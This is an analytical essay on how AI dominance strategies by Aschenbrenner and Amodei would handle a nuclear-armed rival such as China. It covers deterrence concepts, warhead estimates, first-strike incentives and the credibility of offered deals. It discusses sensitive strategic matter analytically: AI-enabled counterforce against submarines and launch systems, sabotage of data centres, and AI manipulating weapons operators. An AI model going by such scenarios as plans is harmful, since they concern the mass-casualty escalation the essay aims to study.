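# How Strategies for Democratic AI Dominance Treat a Cornered Nuclear Rival

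## What are these strategies, and why does a rival's nuclear arsenal matter to them?

Since 2024, several influential writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed dominance strategies, in which the United States and other democracies would win a commanding lead in AI and then use it to set terms for China, Russia and other autocracies. Advocates think that advanced AI will soon determine which states hold military and economic power, and that the world would be far worse if autocracies held that power than if democracies did. But China and Russia have nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, and they would still have them if they fell behind in AI.

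### The four steps and the main texts

Versions of the strategy differ in detail but share an outline:

1. Gain a lead. Democratic countries build the most capable AI first and protect it from theft.
2. Deny chips to rivals. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making them, so export controls can slow a rival down.
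3. Turn the lead into military superiority. AI systems, working in huge numbers, design weapons, run cyber operations and analyse intelligence faster than the rival can match.
4. Offer terms. The rival receives a share of AI's benefits and, in some versions, a promise that the stronger side will leave its internal affairs alone. In return it accepts rules that the stronger side has largely written.

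If the third step succeeds completely, the leader has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough that it could defeat or coerce any rival with losses it would accept.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to give its owner an edge "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear who will win.

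Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about the good AI could do, but it also sets out his entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits.

Amodei, still head of Anthropic, returned to the subject twice in 2026. His *The Adolescence of Technology* surveys five dangers, one of which is that a dictator or a rogue company uses AI to gain dominant power over the world. In it he repeats his definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

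Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, turns the entente into a list of policies. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and use AI to defend one another. The coalition would admit more countries as they met its standards.

Aschenbrenner would offer the deal late, when the rival can already see that it has lost, but Amodei's coalition would recruit from the start. Ideally, it would end up including the whole world.

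The strategy goes by several names. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes it, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, speak of an "entente" while others privately say "hegemony" or "crush China". Even an admiring essay, Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, says the future described in *Machines of Loving Grace* might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

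### How far official US policy resembles them

American policy in late 2026 looks much like the first half of this outline. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe it as a set of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages. The United States also restricts exports of frontier chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei credits those controls with a major part of the American lead and wants Congress to tighten them. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than any the rules then allowed, to approved customers in China.

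The nearest thing to an entente is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to semiconductors. Stratfor's *U.S., Five Others To Sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2025) listed Australia, Japan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea as the planned first partners and described the group's purpose as countering China. By June 2026 the group had 24 members, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). News of a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, came on November 16. In it, the United States, India and eight other countries undertake to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no trade restrictions for now,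 according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

US policy resembles these strategies less in what it wants an AI lead for. US officials present Pax Silica as an economic project and AI as a source of growth that governments should not constrain. Amodei objects to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy; he thinks it will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. Mazarr and Agachi, writing for RAND, found that even after the Action Plan, a comprehensive national strategy was getting relatively little attention. No public US policy matches Aschenbrenner's sequence, in which the United States first wins and then sets its terms.

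Meanwhile, Trump is dealing with both rivals directly. On November 19, 2026, he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders. In their declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and made no commitment to reduce arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

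### The vocabulary of deterrence

Nuclear strategists have a small set of terms for the problem that a losing rival poses.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Britain, for example, always keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea, so it could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every military base in the country.

When two enemies both have this ability, each knows that it would be ruined if it launched a nuclear attack on the other. This condition, called mutual deterrence, existed between the United States and the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War and still exists between the United States and Russia.

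Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system to prevent retaliation. It differs from punishment, in which the same missiles would be aimed at cities instead of silos. Counterforce can also be non-nuclear, such as a cyberattack that stops launch orders from reaching the silos. Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrents is, in effect, that AI would make counterforce work.

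A preventive attack is one that a state launches now because it expects to be much weaker later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb and no attack was imminent, because Israel's leaders feared what the reactor would later allow Iraq to do.

A pre-emptive attack is one a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking.

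A race for AI can create both motives. A state that sees itself falling further behind each year has a preventive reason to act. If it then detects signs, true or false, that the leader is about to attack its missiles, it also has a pre-emptive reason and may have only minutes to decide.

### What the three arsenals look like now

The most detailed public figures come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally that they have since updated, give these estimates for early 2026:

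| Country | Deployed strategic warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed strategic warheads are on long-range missiles or at heavy bomber bases. The military stockpile includes these plus warheads in storage that the armed forces could still use. The totals for Russia and the United States also include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

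All of these figures are estimates, because governments keep the true numbers secret. They became harder to check in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired and its public declarations ended. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also puts China's stockpile at about 620. The same researchers lead both projects, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, but the US government's figures are close. The commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's December 2025 report, which placed China's "in the low 600s through 2024".

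Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Growing from 620 warheads to 1,000 by then would take about 75 to 95 new warheads a year, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. Still, a former head of Strategic Command has said that China outpaced every earlier American estimate, so one slow year is weak evidence that growth will stay slow this decade.

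A nuclear force's readiness matters as much as its size. Russia and the United States hold nearly all of the roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide. China stores the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, which makes its force slower to use and, in principle, easier to destroy before launch. That is changing too. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and US officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda see these deployments, and the early-warning system China is developing, as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability.

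### The cornered rival

A cornered rival is a state that expects to lose its deterrent, its independence or its regime, and still has nuclear weapons it can use. The idea matters because a state can have nuclear weapons without being able to train a competitive AI model. Warheads and ballistic missiles are mid-twentieth-century technology. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has about 60 assembled warheads.

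A nuclear arsenal can do terrible damage even after most of it has been destroyed. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of China's warheads would leave 31, and one that destroyed 99 percent of Russia's stockpile would leave 44. Some of the survivors might have no working missile or no one able to order a launch, but a single warhead that reached a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The leader's own cities therefore remain at risk until it can find and stop almost all of a rival's warheads, even if it is ahead in every other respect.

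Deterrence restrains a state because that state has something to lose. In ordinary times, the leaders of China and Russia have much to lose, including their rule, their countries' independence, and their standing as great powers. A dominance strategy puts these in doubt, so the closer the country leading in AI comes to a decisive advantage, the less its rival may have to lose by acting.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's leaders value keeping their present position at 100 and nuclear war at 0. Let X be the value of the position they expect to hold if they let the AI race run its course. They could instead try to halt the front-runner with a drastic act, such as sabotage, a blockade, a nuclear threat or an attack on data centres. Let p be the chance that this succeeds and saves their present position. If failure means nuclear war, acting is the better choice whenever 100 × p is greater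 than X. Leaders who expect to remain secure, with X at 90, would need a better than 90 percent chance of success, while leaders who expect something close to subjugation, with X at 20, would need only a little over 20 percent.

Real choices are less stark, since most failed sabotage would not end in nuclear war and decision-makers can wait for better information. The sketch also treats p as fixed, but p should fall as the leader pulls ahead and its defences improve. A rival that waits until the advantage is complete may have no way left to stop the leader. If so, the most dangerous period comes before the leader has won, when the rival can see where events are heading and can still interrupt them. The rival will also act on its own guesses about X and p, which may be badly wrong.

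The leader can raise X by making a generous offer, provided the rival believes the leader will keep its word after the balance has shifted. A dominance strategy therefore depends on the leader either offering terms good and credible enough to keep the rival from gambling, or getting through the dangerous period before the rival decides to act.

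## How does Situational Awareness expect China to respond?

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects China to race hard, steal what it can, and accept American terms once it sees that it cannot win. He thinks it might also attack American data centres before then. He makes most of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on competition between states. He adds to it in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter predicting that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence. He goes further, and talks most frankly about what could go wrong, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2024, when the essay came out.

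### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner predicts that by about 2027 companies will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a skilled person's job at a computer, and that they will use it to improve AI. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he gives a cautious schedule in which AI can do more than 90 percent of AI research by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence follows in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to then spread to other fields, as billions of AI systems solve robotics, do a century's worth of research in a few years, and run factories in which robots build more robots.

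In Situational Awareness, superintelligence arrives first, as software in a few large data centres, and the new weapons and robot factories come later. This order matters for China because, in between, the leading country is about to become far stronger than anyone else but has little new hardware to defend itself with.

Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because each of those years would bring a decade or more of ordinary military progress. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks even a lead of a few months might be decisive.

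Situational Awareness says this advantage would probably extend to nuclear weapons. It describes better sensors that would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that would sabotage them, and automated factories that would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Aschenbrenner was a little more careful in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He admitted some uncertainty about how easily a country could get this far, but was "pretty confident" that one could if it had had superintelligence for two years and had built the robots.

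Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months to make sure that it can control its AI systems, while a country two months ahead can't. But if the United States is two years ahead and spends six months on safety, it has only 18 months left to turn superintelligence into weapons before China has superintelligence too. That is less than the two years he is confident would give it a decisive advantage.

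### What he expects China to do before it loses

Aschenbrenner first expects China to make a full-scale effort to catch up. As AI starts to replace software engineers and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters, he expects the Chinese leadership to see that falling behind would threaten its power. China could then try to outbuild the United States. Aschenbrenner thinks electricity will limit the largest clusters more than chips will, and he notes that China added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

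China could also steal American AI technology. The chapter of *Situational Awareness* on laboratory security distinguishes the research secrets behind a model from its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. It argues that the secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and that stealing the weights of an AI that can do AI research would wipe out the American lead at once. *Situational Awareness* expects China to spend billions of dollars on the attempt, employ thousands of people, and perhaps send special-operations teams.

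In 2024 he thought this would probably succeed. "The secrets probably won't be locked down," he told Patel, adding that without secrecy there would be a desperate race instead of a clear American victory or a deal. The deal with China is therefore his best case, which the United States could reach if it guarded its AI laboratories like military sites.

If theft fails and China falls behind, Aschenbrenner expects it to be tempted to attack. He wants the United States to offer a deal, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI. He writes that incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. He explains in a footnote that every country will be racing towards its own superintelligence, with limited time before the leader is permanently ahead. The others will want to disable the leader's computing clusters before it can build something like an impenetrable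 missile defence.

Speaking to Patel, he applied this to China. He imagined that the United States was ahead and had superintelligence in its data centres, but had not yet built robot factories. China would know that the United States was about to take a decisive lead and that destroying a data centre could prevent this. "They might get desperate," he said. In *The Project*, he includes fending off "all-out attacks by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) among the duties of whoever runs the American programme.

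Situational Awareness proposes protecting the data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. It compares this to the defence of West Berlin, when Eisenhower and Kennedy threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear war. It calls this "a terrible option", but probably the only one available early on.

The United States might also be tempted to strike first. Aschenbrenner told Patel that it should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", referring to the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. China would then have a pre-emptive motive to strike, because it would fear an American attack on its data centres, in addition to its preventive motive, the fear of losing the race.

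Situational Awareness also sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the AI race will coincide with a world war, and adds, "Then all bets are off." Some forecasters expected AGI around 2027, the same year in which many Taiwan specialists thought China would be ready to invade the island, where most advanced AI chips are made. The paper does not say how the deal would work during such a war.

### What the offer contains

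Aschenbrenner describes the offer three times, with somewhat different terms.

| Version | What the United States gives | What the other side gives |
|---|---|---|
| "The Free World Must Prevail" | A noninterference guarantee and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | Acceptance of nonproliferation and safety norms |
| *The Project* | A share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against the other side | No superintelligence project of its own, safety commitments, and limits on uses with military potential |
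| Interview with Patel | Shared benefits, no use of superintelligence against China, and a "slice of the galaxy" | A limit on its computing power relative to other countries', and acceptance of a US-led order |

The version in *The Project* is for a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and he does not name China there. The other two are for China, though the one in the main chapter also extends to "other adversaries".

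The noninterference guarantee would have a large exception. Under the terms in *The Project*, a country would give up building the technology that Aschenbrenner thinks will decide national power, and the United States would enforce the ban if necessary. To do that, it would have to check what other countries were running in their data centres and shut down whatever broke the rules. Chinese leaders could reasonably call this interference in their most important affairs.

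Aschenbrenner also told Patel that the United States would need to maintain mutually assured destruction with Russia, China and North Korea. This would make the offer more attractive, because a working deterrent would give China some protection even if the United States broke its promises. But he does not include this in any version of the offer, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. The United States would have to hold back the missile defences and submarine-hunting sensors that he expects to give it a decisive advantage, and China would need some way to check that the United States had done so.

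*Situational Awareness* says little about Russia, which has about seven times as many warheads in its military stockpile as China. In *The Project*, Russia appears beside North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups among the actors that the United States must stop from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage. *Situational Awareness* does not discuss what Russia might do with its existing weapons while the United States was stopping it.

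### Why would China wait for the offer?

Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China would not invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona if an American victory was its worst outcome and was already on the way. Taiwan is close to the Chinese coast, and missiles can reach data centres because they are above ground. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation, but conceded that China "might just blow it up" anyway, or attack in a way that nobody could trace. He agreed that invading Taiwan looked appealing, since American naval capacity would be at a low point in the late 2020s. He briefly added that a remote cut-off could deactivate the chipmaking machines, so China might gain little by seizing them. Apart from this and the nuclear threat, he gave no reason for China to hold back.

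The argument depends on whether China's leaders lose the means to interfere before they become convinced that they have lost. If they do, accepting the offer is probably the best option left to them. If they see defeat coming while they can still interfere, they pass through the dangerous period described earlier.

Aschenbrenner's account suggests the second order. He told Patel that American victory would become clear once the United States had secured its secrets, built a 100-gigawatt computing cluster and found the power to run it. China could watch much of that construction by satellite, and all of these steps could happen before the first robot army exists. In *The Project*, he expects China to have noticed the race and begun a formidable effort of its own by about 2027. He expects superintelligence by 2030, and thinks today's American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.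 If those dates are right, the dangerous period could last for years.

A very fast transition would shorten the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking alone, within months and before anyone has built new weapons. But if China expected that, it would have reason to attack before the United States finished training such a system, so the dangerous period would also start earlier.

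Secrecy might also help, if the United States could hide its progress until its data centres were safe and then reveal its lead. Aschenbrenner wants strict secrecy about research methods in any case, but hiding a trillion-dollar national project from China's intelligence services would be much harder. He devotes a chapter to warning against underestimating them.

The remaining option is the nuclear threat, which could work, as it did in Berlin, and would not require new technology. But it is a weak defence against sabotage that nobody can trace, and it would lose force as China became cornered, with little left to lose. Until the United States has its decisive advantage, its AI programme would rely on the same mutual deterrence that the advantage is supposed to overcome.

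The best reason to think China would wait is that it might not believe it was losing. Governments that fall behind often expect to recover, and China could reasonably hope to do so as long as it could steal American models or build more power stations. While it still hoped to win, it would have little reason to risk a nuclear war.

However, better security would reduce that hope. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that China could probably steal an AGI's weights even if a private company did everything possible to protect them, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10 percent. Suppose, on the scale used earlier, that China's leaders value staying level with the United States at 80 and losing the race at 20, and that theft is their only way to stay level. If they think theft has a 60 percent chance of working, their expected position is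 worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. If tighter security cuts that chance to 5 percent, their position is worth 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23. A drastic attack would have needed a more than 56 percent chance of success to be worth trying before, but would now need only a little more than 23 percent.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the offer, which could make losing less bad for China. The United States also has good reasons to protect its models from theft by other governments and terrorists. But the security that Aschenbrenner considers essential to winning would make China more willing to gamble, unless it received a believable offer at about the same time.

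Aschenbrenner usually responds to danger by calling for a bigger lead. He argues that the greatest risks come from a close race, in which both sides cut corners on safety and keep inventing weapons that upset the balance. A bigger lead would reduce the pressure to rush. But in the first strike he described to Patel, the attacker is behind and sees the leader about to pull out of reach. A bigger lead does not remove that motive to strike and could strengthen it. It would help if the United States used the extra time to harden and disperse its data centres before China became alarmed.

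### Would the case against a treaty also sink the deal?

One alternative is to negotiate while neither side is winning. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because a country could abandon the agreement and race ahead before the others could respond, which arms-control specialists call breakout.

*Situational Awareness* argues in a footnote that arms control works when cheating gains little. The nuclear agreements that began in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one had secretly built thousands more, the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much more fragile, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. It likens AI to the second case. If a lead of a few months is decisive, each side will be tempted to start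 a secret crash programme, and each will fear that the other already has.

Patel suggested that AI might be easier to police than nuclear weapons. Large data centres are visible from space, use enormous amounts of electricity and cannot move, so other countries could detect a violation and destroy the site with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner did not dispute this, but replied that this vulnerability is what makes the period so volatile. The vulnerability is destabilising, but it could also help hold a treaty together, because a country has less to gain by cheating if it expects to lose its data centres as a result.

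Elsewhere in the essay he gives a better reason to doubt a treaty. He thinks that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and that someone could explain the most important ones in an hour-long phone call. A country could keep to an agreed number of chips and still pull ahead by using them better, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

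The later deal addresses this problem, at least for the United States. If the United States is years ahead and China has agreed to limit its computing power, a secret Chinese programme would start so far behind that the United States could detect it and respond. This is why Aschenbrenner can reject a treaty between equals and still favour a deal made after the United States has won the race.

By Aschenbrenner's own test, China has reason to doubt his deal. He says an agreement is stable when neither side could gain much by breaking it. The United States could gain a lot by breaking this one, because it would already have the decisive advantage and could withdraw its guarantee whenever it liked. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem. When Patel asked whether the promise would be credible, Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help enforce it, but he did not say who would control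 them.

Giving China more computing power would let it protect itself, but Aschenbrenner explained earlier in the interview why he would not accept that. If Middle Eastern governments seized a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the United States would be left with a lead of three to one. He thought this was too close, since a quarter might be enough to design terrible biological weapons. Presumably he would want China's limit set below a quarter. A limit low enough to reassure the United States would probably leave China unable to resist if the United States changed its mind.

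The most obvious solution would be for China to keep a working nuclear deterrent, which could protect it without giving it the means to overtake the United States. So it matters that Aschenbrenner mentions preserving mutually assured destruction only in passing.

### What has happened since 2024

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner writes that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong, and he names mutual annihilation among the risks. He now runs a hedge fund named after the essay, which Fortune (2025) profiled in October. The best-known reassessments of his predictions have come from other people.

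In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Philipp Dubach (2026) found that, as of May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true or were on course. The political programme had done much worse. The AI laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later. Still, these political steps were supposed to produce the commanding lead, so the United States is not yet close to being able to make the offer Aschenbrenner described.

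Situational Awareness's account of Chinese AI is out of date. In 2024 it ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories and said that many of them relied heavily on American open-source work. In December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. A gap of months is much closer to the tight race the paper warned of than to the two-year lead it called for. It also gives China's leaders good reason to think they can still win.

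## How does the entente strategy expect rivals to respond?

Dario Amodei expects autocracies to give up the contest without a war, because staying outside his coalition of democracies will become harder and joining it more rewarding. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, imagines a desperate China blowing up a data centre. Amodei and Anthropic have revised the entente strategy several times since 2024, but in its main statements a losing rival either joins the coalition or falls behind, and the rival's nuclear weapons hardly affect the choice.

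### The original bargain

Amodei set out the strategy in one paragraph of *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Tegmark quotes to attack it. The coalition would first seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then combine "robust military superiority" (the stick) with an offer to share AI's benefits (the carrot) with more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. The offer would be a little like the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s.

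As more countries accepted, the coalition's "worst adversaries" would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to take the same bargain as everyone else, giving up the competition in return for the benefits and not having to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, but he warns that balancing carrot and stick would take extraordinarily wise decisions.

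In a footnote, he credits the name to a then-forthcoming RAND paper that laid out roughly the same strategy. It is unclear whether RAND ever published the paper.

The bargain makes sense for most countries. Brazil or Indonesia has no leading AI company and could not win an AI race alone, so it would give up little by joining. Each new member would also make the coalition a bigger market and a stronger ally, which would attract others. But even if the terms were the same for everyone, China would have to give up its best chance of becoming the world's strongest power. Many other countries joining would therefore be weak evidence that China would follow.

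Amodei's paragraph doesn't consider that a nuclear-armed rival could refuse both to join and to fight, relying on its arsenal to deter an invasion. North Korea has done this for years, and although it is poor and isolated, it has not been conquered.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that if some regimes remain committed to repression, the coalition will be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them. Containment is less threatening than a demand to surrender, but whether a rival could accept containment depends on how far behind it expects to fall and whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

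### How large a lead does the coalition want?

Amodei put no figure on the lead in 2024. He explained why he wanted a lead in a January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes. He argued that if China can get millions of advanced chips, both countries will have powerful AI and the world will be bipolar. If it can't, the world will be unipolar, at least for a while. He doubted that a bipolar world would stay balanced, because even with equal AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build the weapons.

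Amodei gives two more reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a country that is ahead may pull further ahead, and he wants to make sure an autocracy doesn't reach that point first. Even if several powers stayed evenly matched, each autocracy could still use AI against its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. He compares this to the rival empires of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

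Amodei also wants to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens nobody abroad, so Chinese leaders could not satisfy him just by promising to leave other countries alone. A coalition that wanted only to protect itself could stop once it was safe from attack.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gave the first figure for the lead. In the better of its two possible futures, the United States tightens its export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. An American laboratory makes a major advance that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the worse future, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does.

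Anthropic thinks the larger lead is achievable because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total production of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, but also to smuggled chips, data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The last three are the Chinese responses that Anthropic discusses in most detail. In the better future it describes, the United States blocks them, and Chinese AI companies lose almost all their foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. The United States then has "significant leverage" to encourage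 Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

In that future, China doesn't try anything more forceful, such as attacking a data centre, blockading Taiwan or making a nuclear threat. Anthropic mentions Taiwan only in a list of democracies whose companies have helped build the most advanced chips.

Anthropic says it is confident because an overwhelming American advantage in AI would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Such an advantage could plausibly deter an opportunistic attack, since a Chinese government comfortable with its position would think hard before invading a neighbour whose allies had much better weapons. But the advantage would not deter a government that expected its position to collapse and still had time to act.

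Some people in China have already noticed the gap. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Amodei made a similar comparison the following month, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

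### Would China expect the lead to last?

If Chinese leaders thought the American lead was temporary, their best response would usually be to wait. Some of what Amodei and Anthropic have written should encourage them to wait. Amodei thinks denying China chips can slow it down for only a few years, because after that it will make its own. Anthropic says calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

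Other passages would worry rivals. Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and describes a cycle in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive while China is still short of chips, and he thinks whoever has it first may be hard to catch. If he is right, China's chip industry could catch up only after the contest was over.

These passages are consistent because a temporary lead in chips could produce a permanent lead in AI. Whether it does depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. A Chinese official who believed him would have reason to think that China had little time to respond.

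One of Amodei's newer proposals might reassure China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants these limits so that safety research can keep up, but they would also restrain the process most likely to make an American lead permanent. China would still need some way to check that American companies were obeying the limits.

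### Whose nuclear deterrent might fail?

Amodei discusses nuclear deterrence most directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he responds to objections to his fear of an autocracy with powerful AI. One is that a country facing conquest by autonomous drones could threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei is "not totally sure" this would work, because powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating an obvious moment to retaliate.

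He accepts that the deterrent may work, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. In a note, he advises nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, and warns that nobody knows which defences would withstand powerful AI.

In this discussion, an autocracy has the better AI and the democracies rely on nuclear weapons for protection. If Amodei's strategy succeeded, the positions would be reversed, and Chinese leaders would have to ask whether their submarines were still hidden and their warning satellites still reliable. They could decide, as Amodei did, that the stakes were too high to assume the best. His answer is to get ahead in AI, but a country that had already fallen behind would have to protect itself some other way, perhaps by building more warheads or preparing to launch them sooner.

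His point about slow takeovers could also apply to the coalition. If democracies weakened an autocracy gradually, through better technology and a freer flow of information, its leaders might never see a moment that justified a nuclear threat. This is probably the best reason to think the entente strategy could avoid a violent end. But the gradual approach works only if the leaders don't recognise what is happening, and Amodei has described the process in public.

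Anthropic and Amodei say even less about a rival's arsenal elsewhere. *2028* mentions nuclear weapons only as something people might misuse AI to help build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses them only for comparison, as when he writes that the most powerful systems may one day need the kind of control governments apply to weaponizable nuclear materials. His plan for mutual defence covers cyberdefence, drones, manufacturing, research and shared intelligence, but not how the coalition would deal with Chinese or Russian missiles.

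The main exception is another note to *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei considers an attacker that bets a democracy won't retaliate with nuclear weapons, since it is unclear whether a democracy would use them against a swarm of drones. He adds that differing assessments of the deterrent "might alter the game theory of nuclear conflict in a destabilizing manner". This concern applies to any two nuclear powers, whichever has the better AI.

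Suppose American officials thought a Chinese warhead had a 5 percent chance of getting through their defences, while Chinese officials put the chance at 90 percent. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government would expect the other to back down, and both might keep escalating. The opposite error is also dangerous, because if Chinese officials wrongly thought their deterrent was about to fail, they might threaten to use it while they still could.

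Amodei doesn't develop the point, and none of his recommendations depends on it. He could reply that some country will be cornered whatever the United States does, since he thinks a lasting balance is unlikely. If China took the lead, the democracies would have to wonder whether their submarines were safe. This is a serious argument for wanting democracies ahead. But a coalition that expects to corner a nuclear power also needs a plan for the period when that power can still strike, and the note doesn't provide one.

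### What would happen to the rival's regime?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the coalition as an arrangement among sovereign states, with each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs". This assurance covers only members, and membership has conditions, so it differs from Aschenbrenner's noninterference guarantee, though the two may sound alike.

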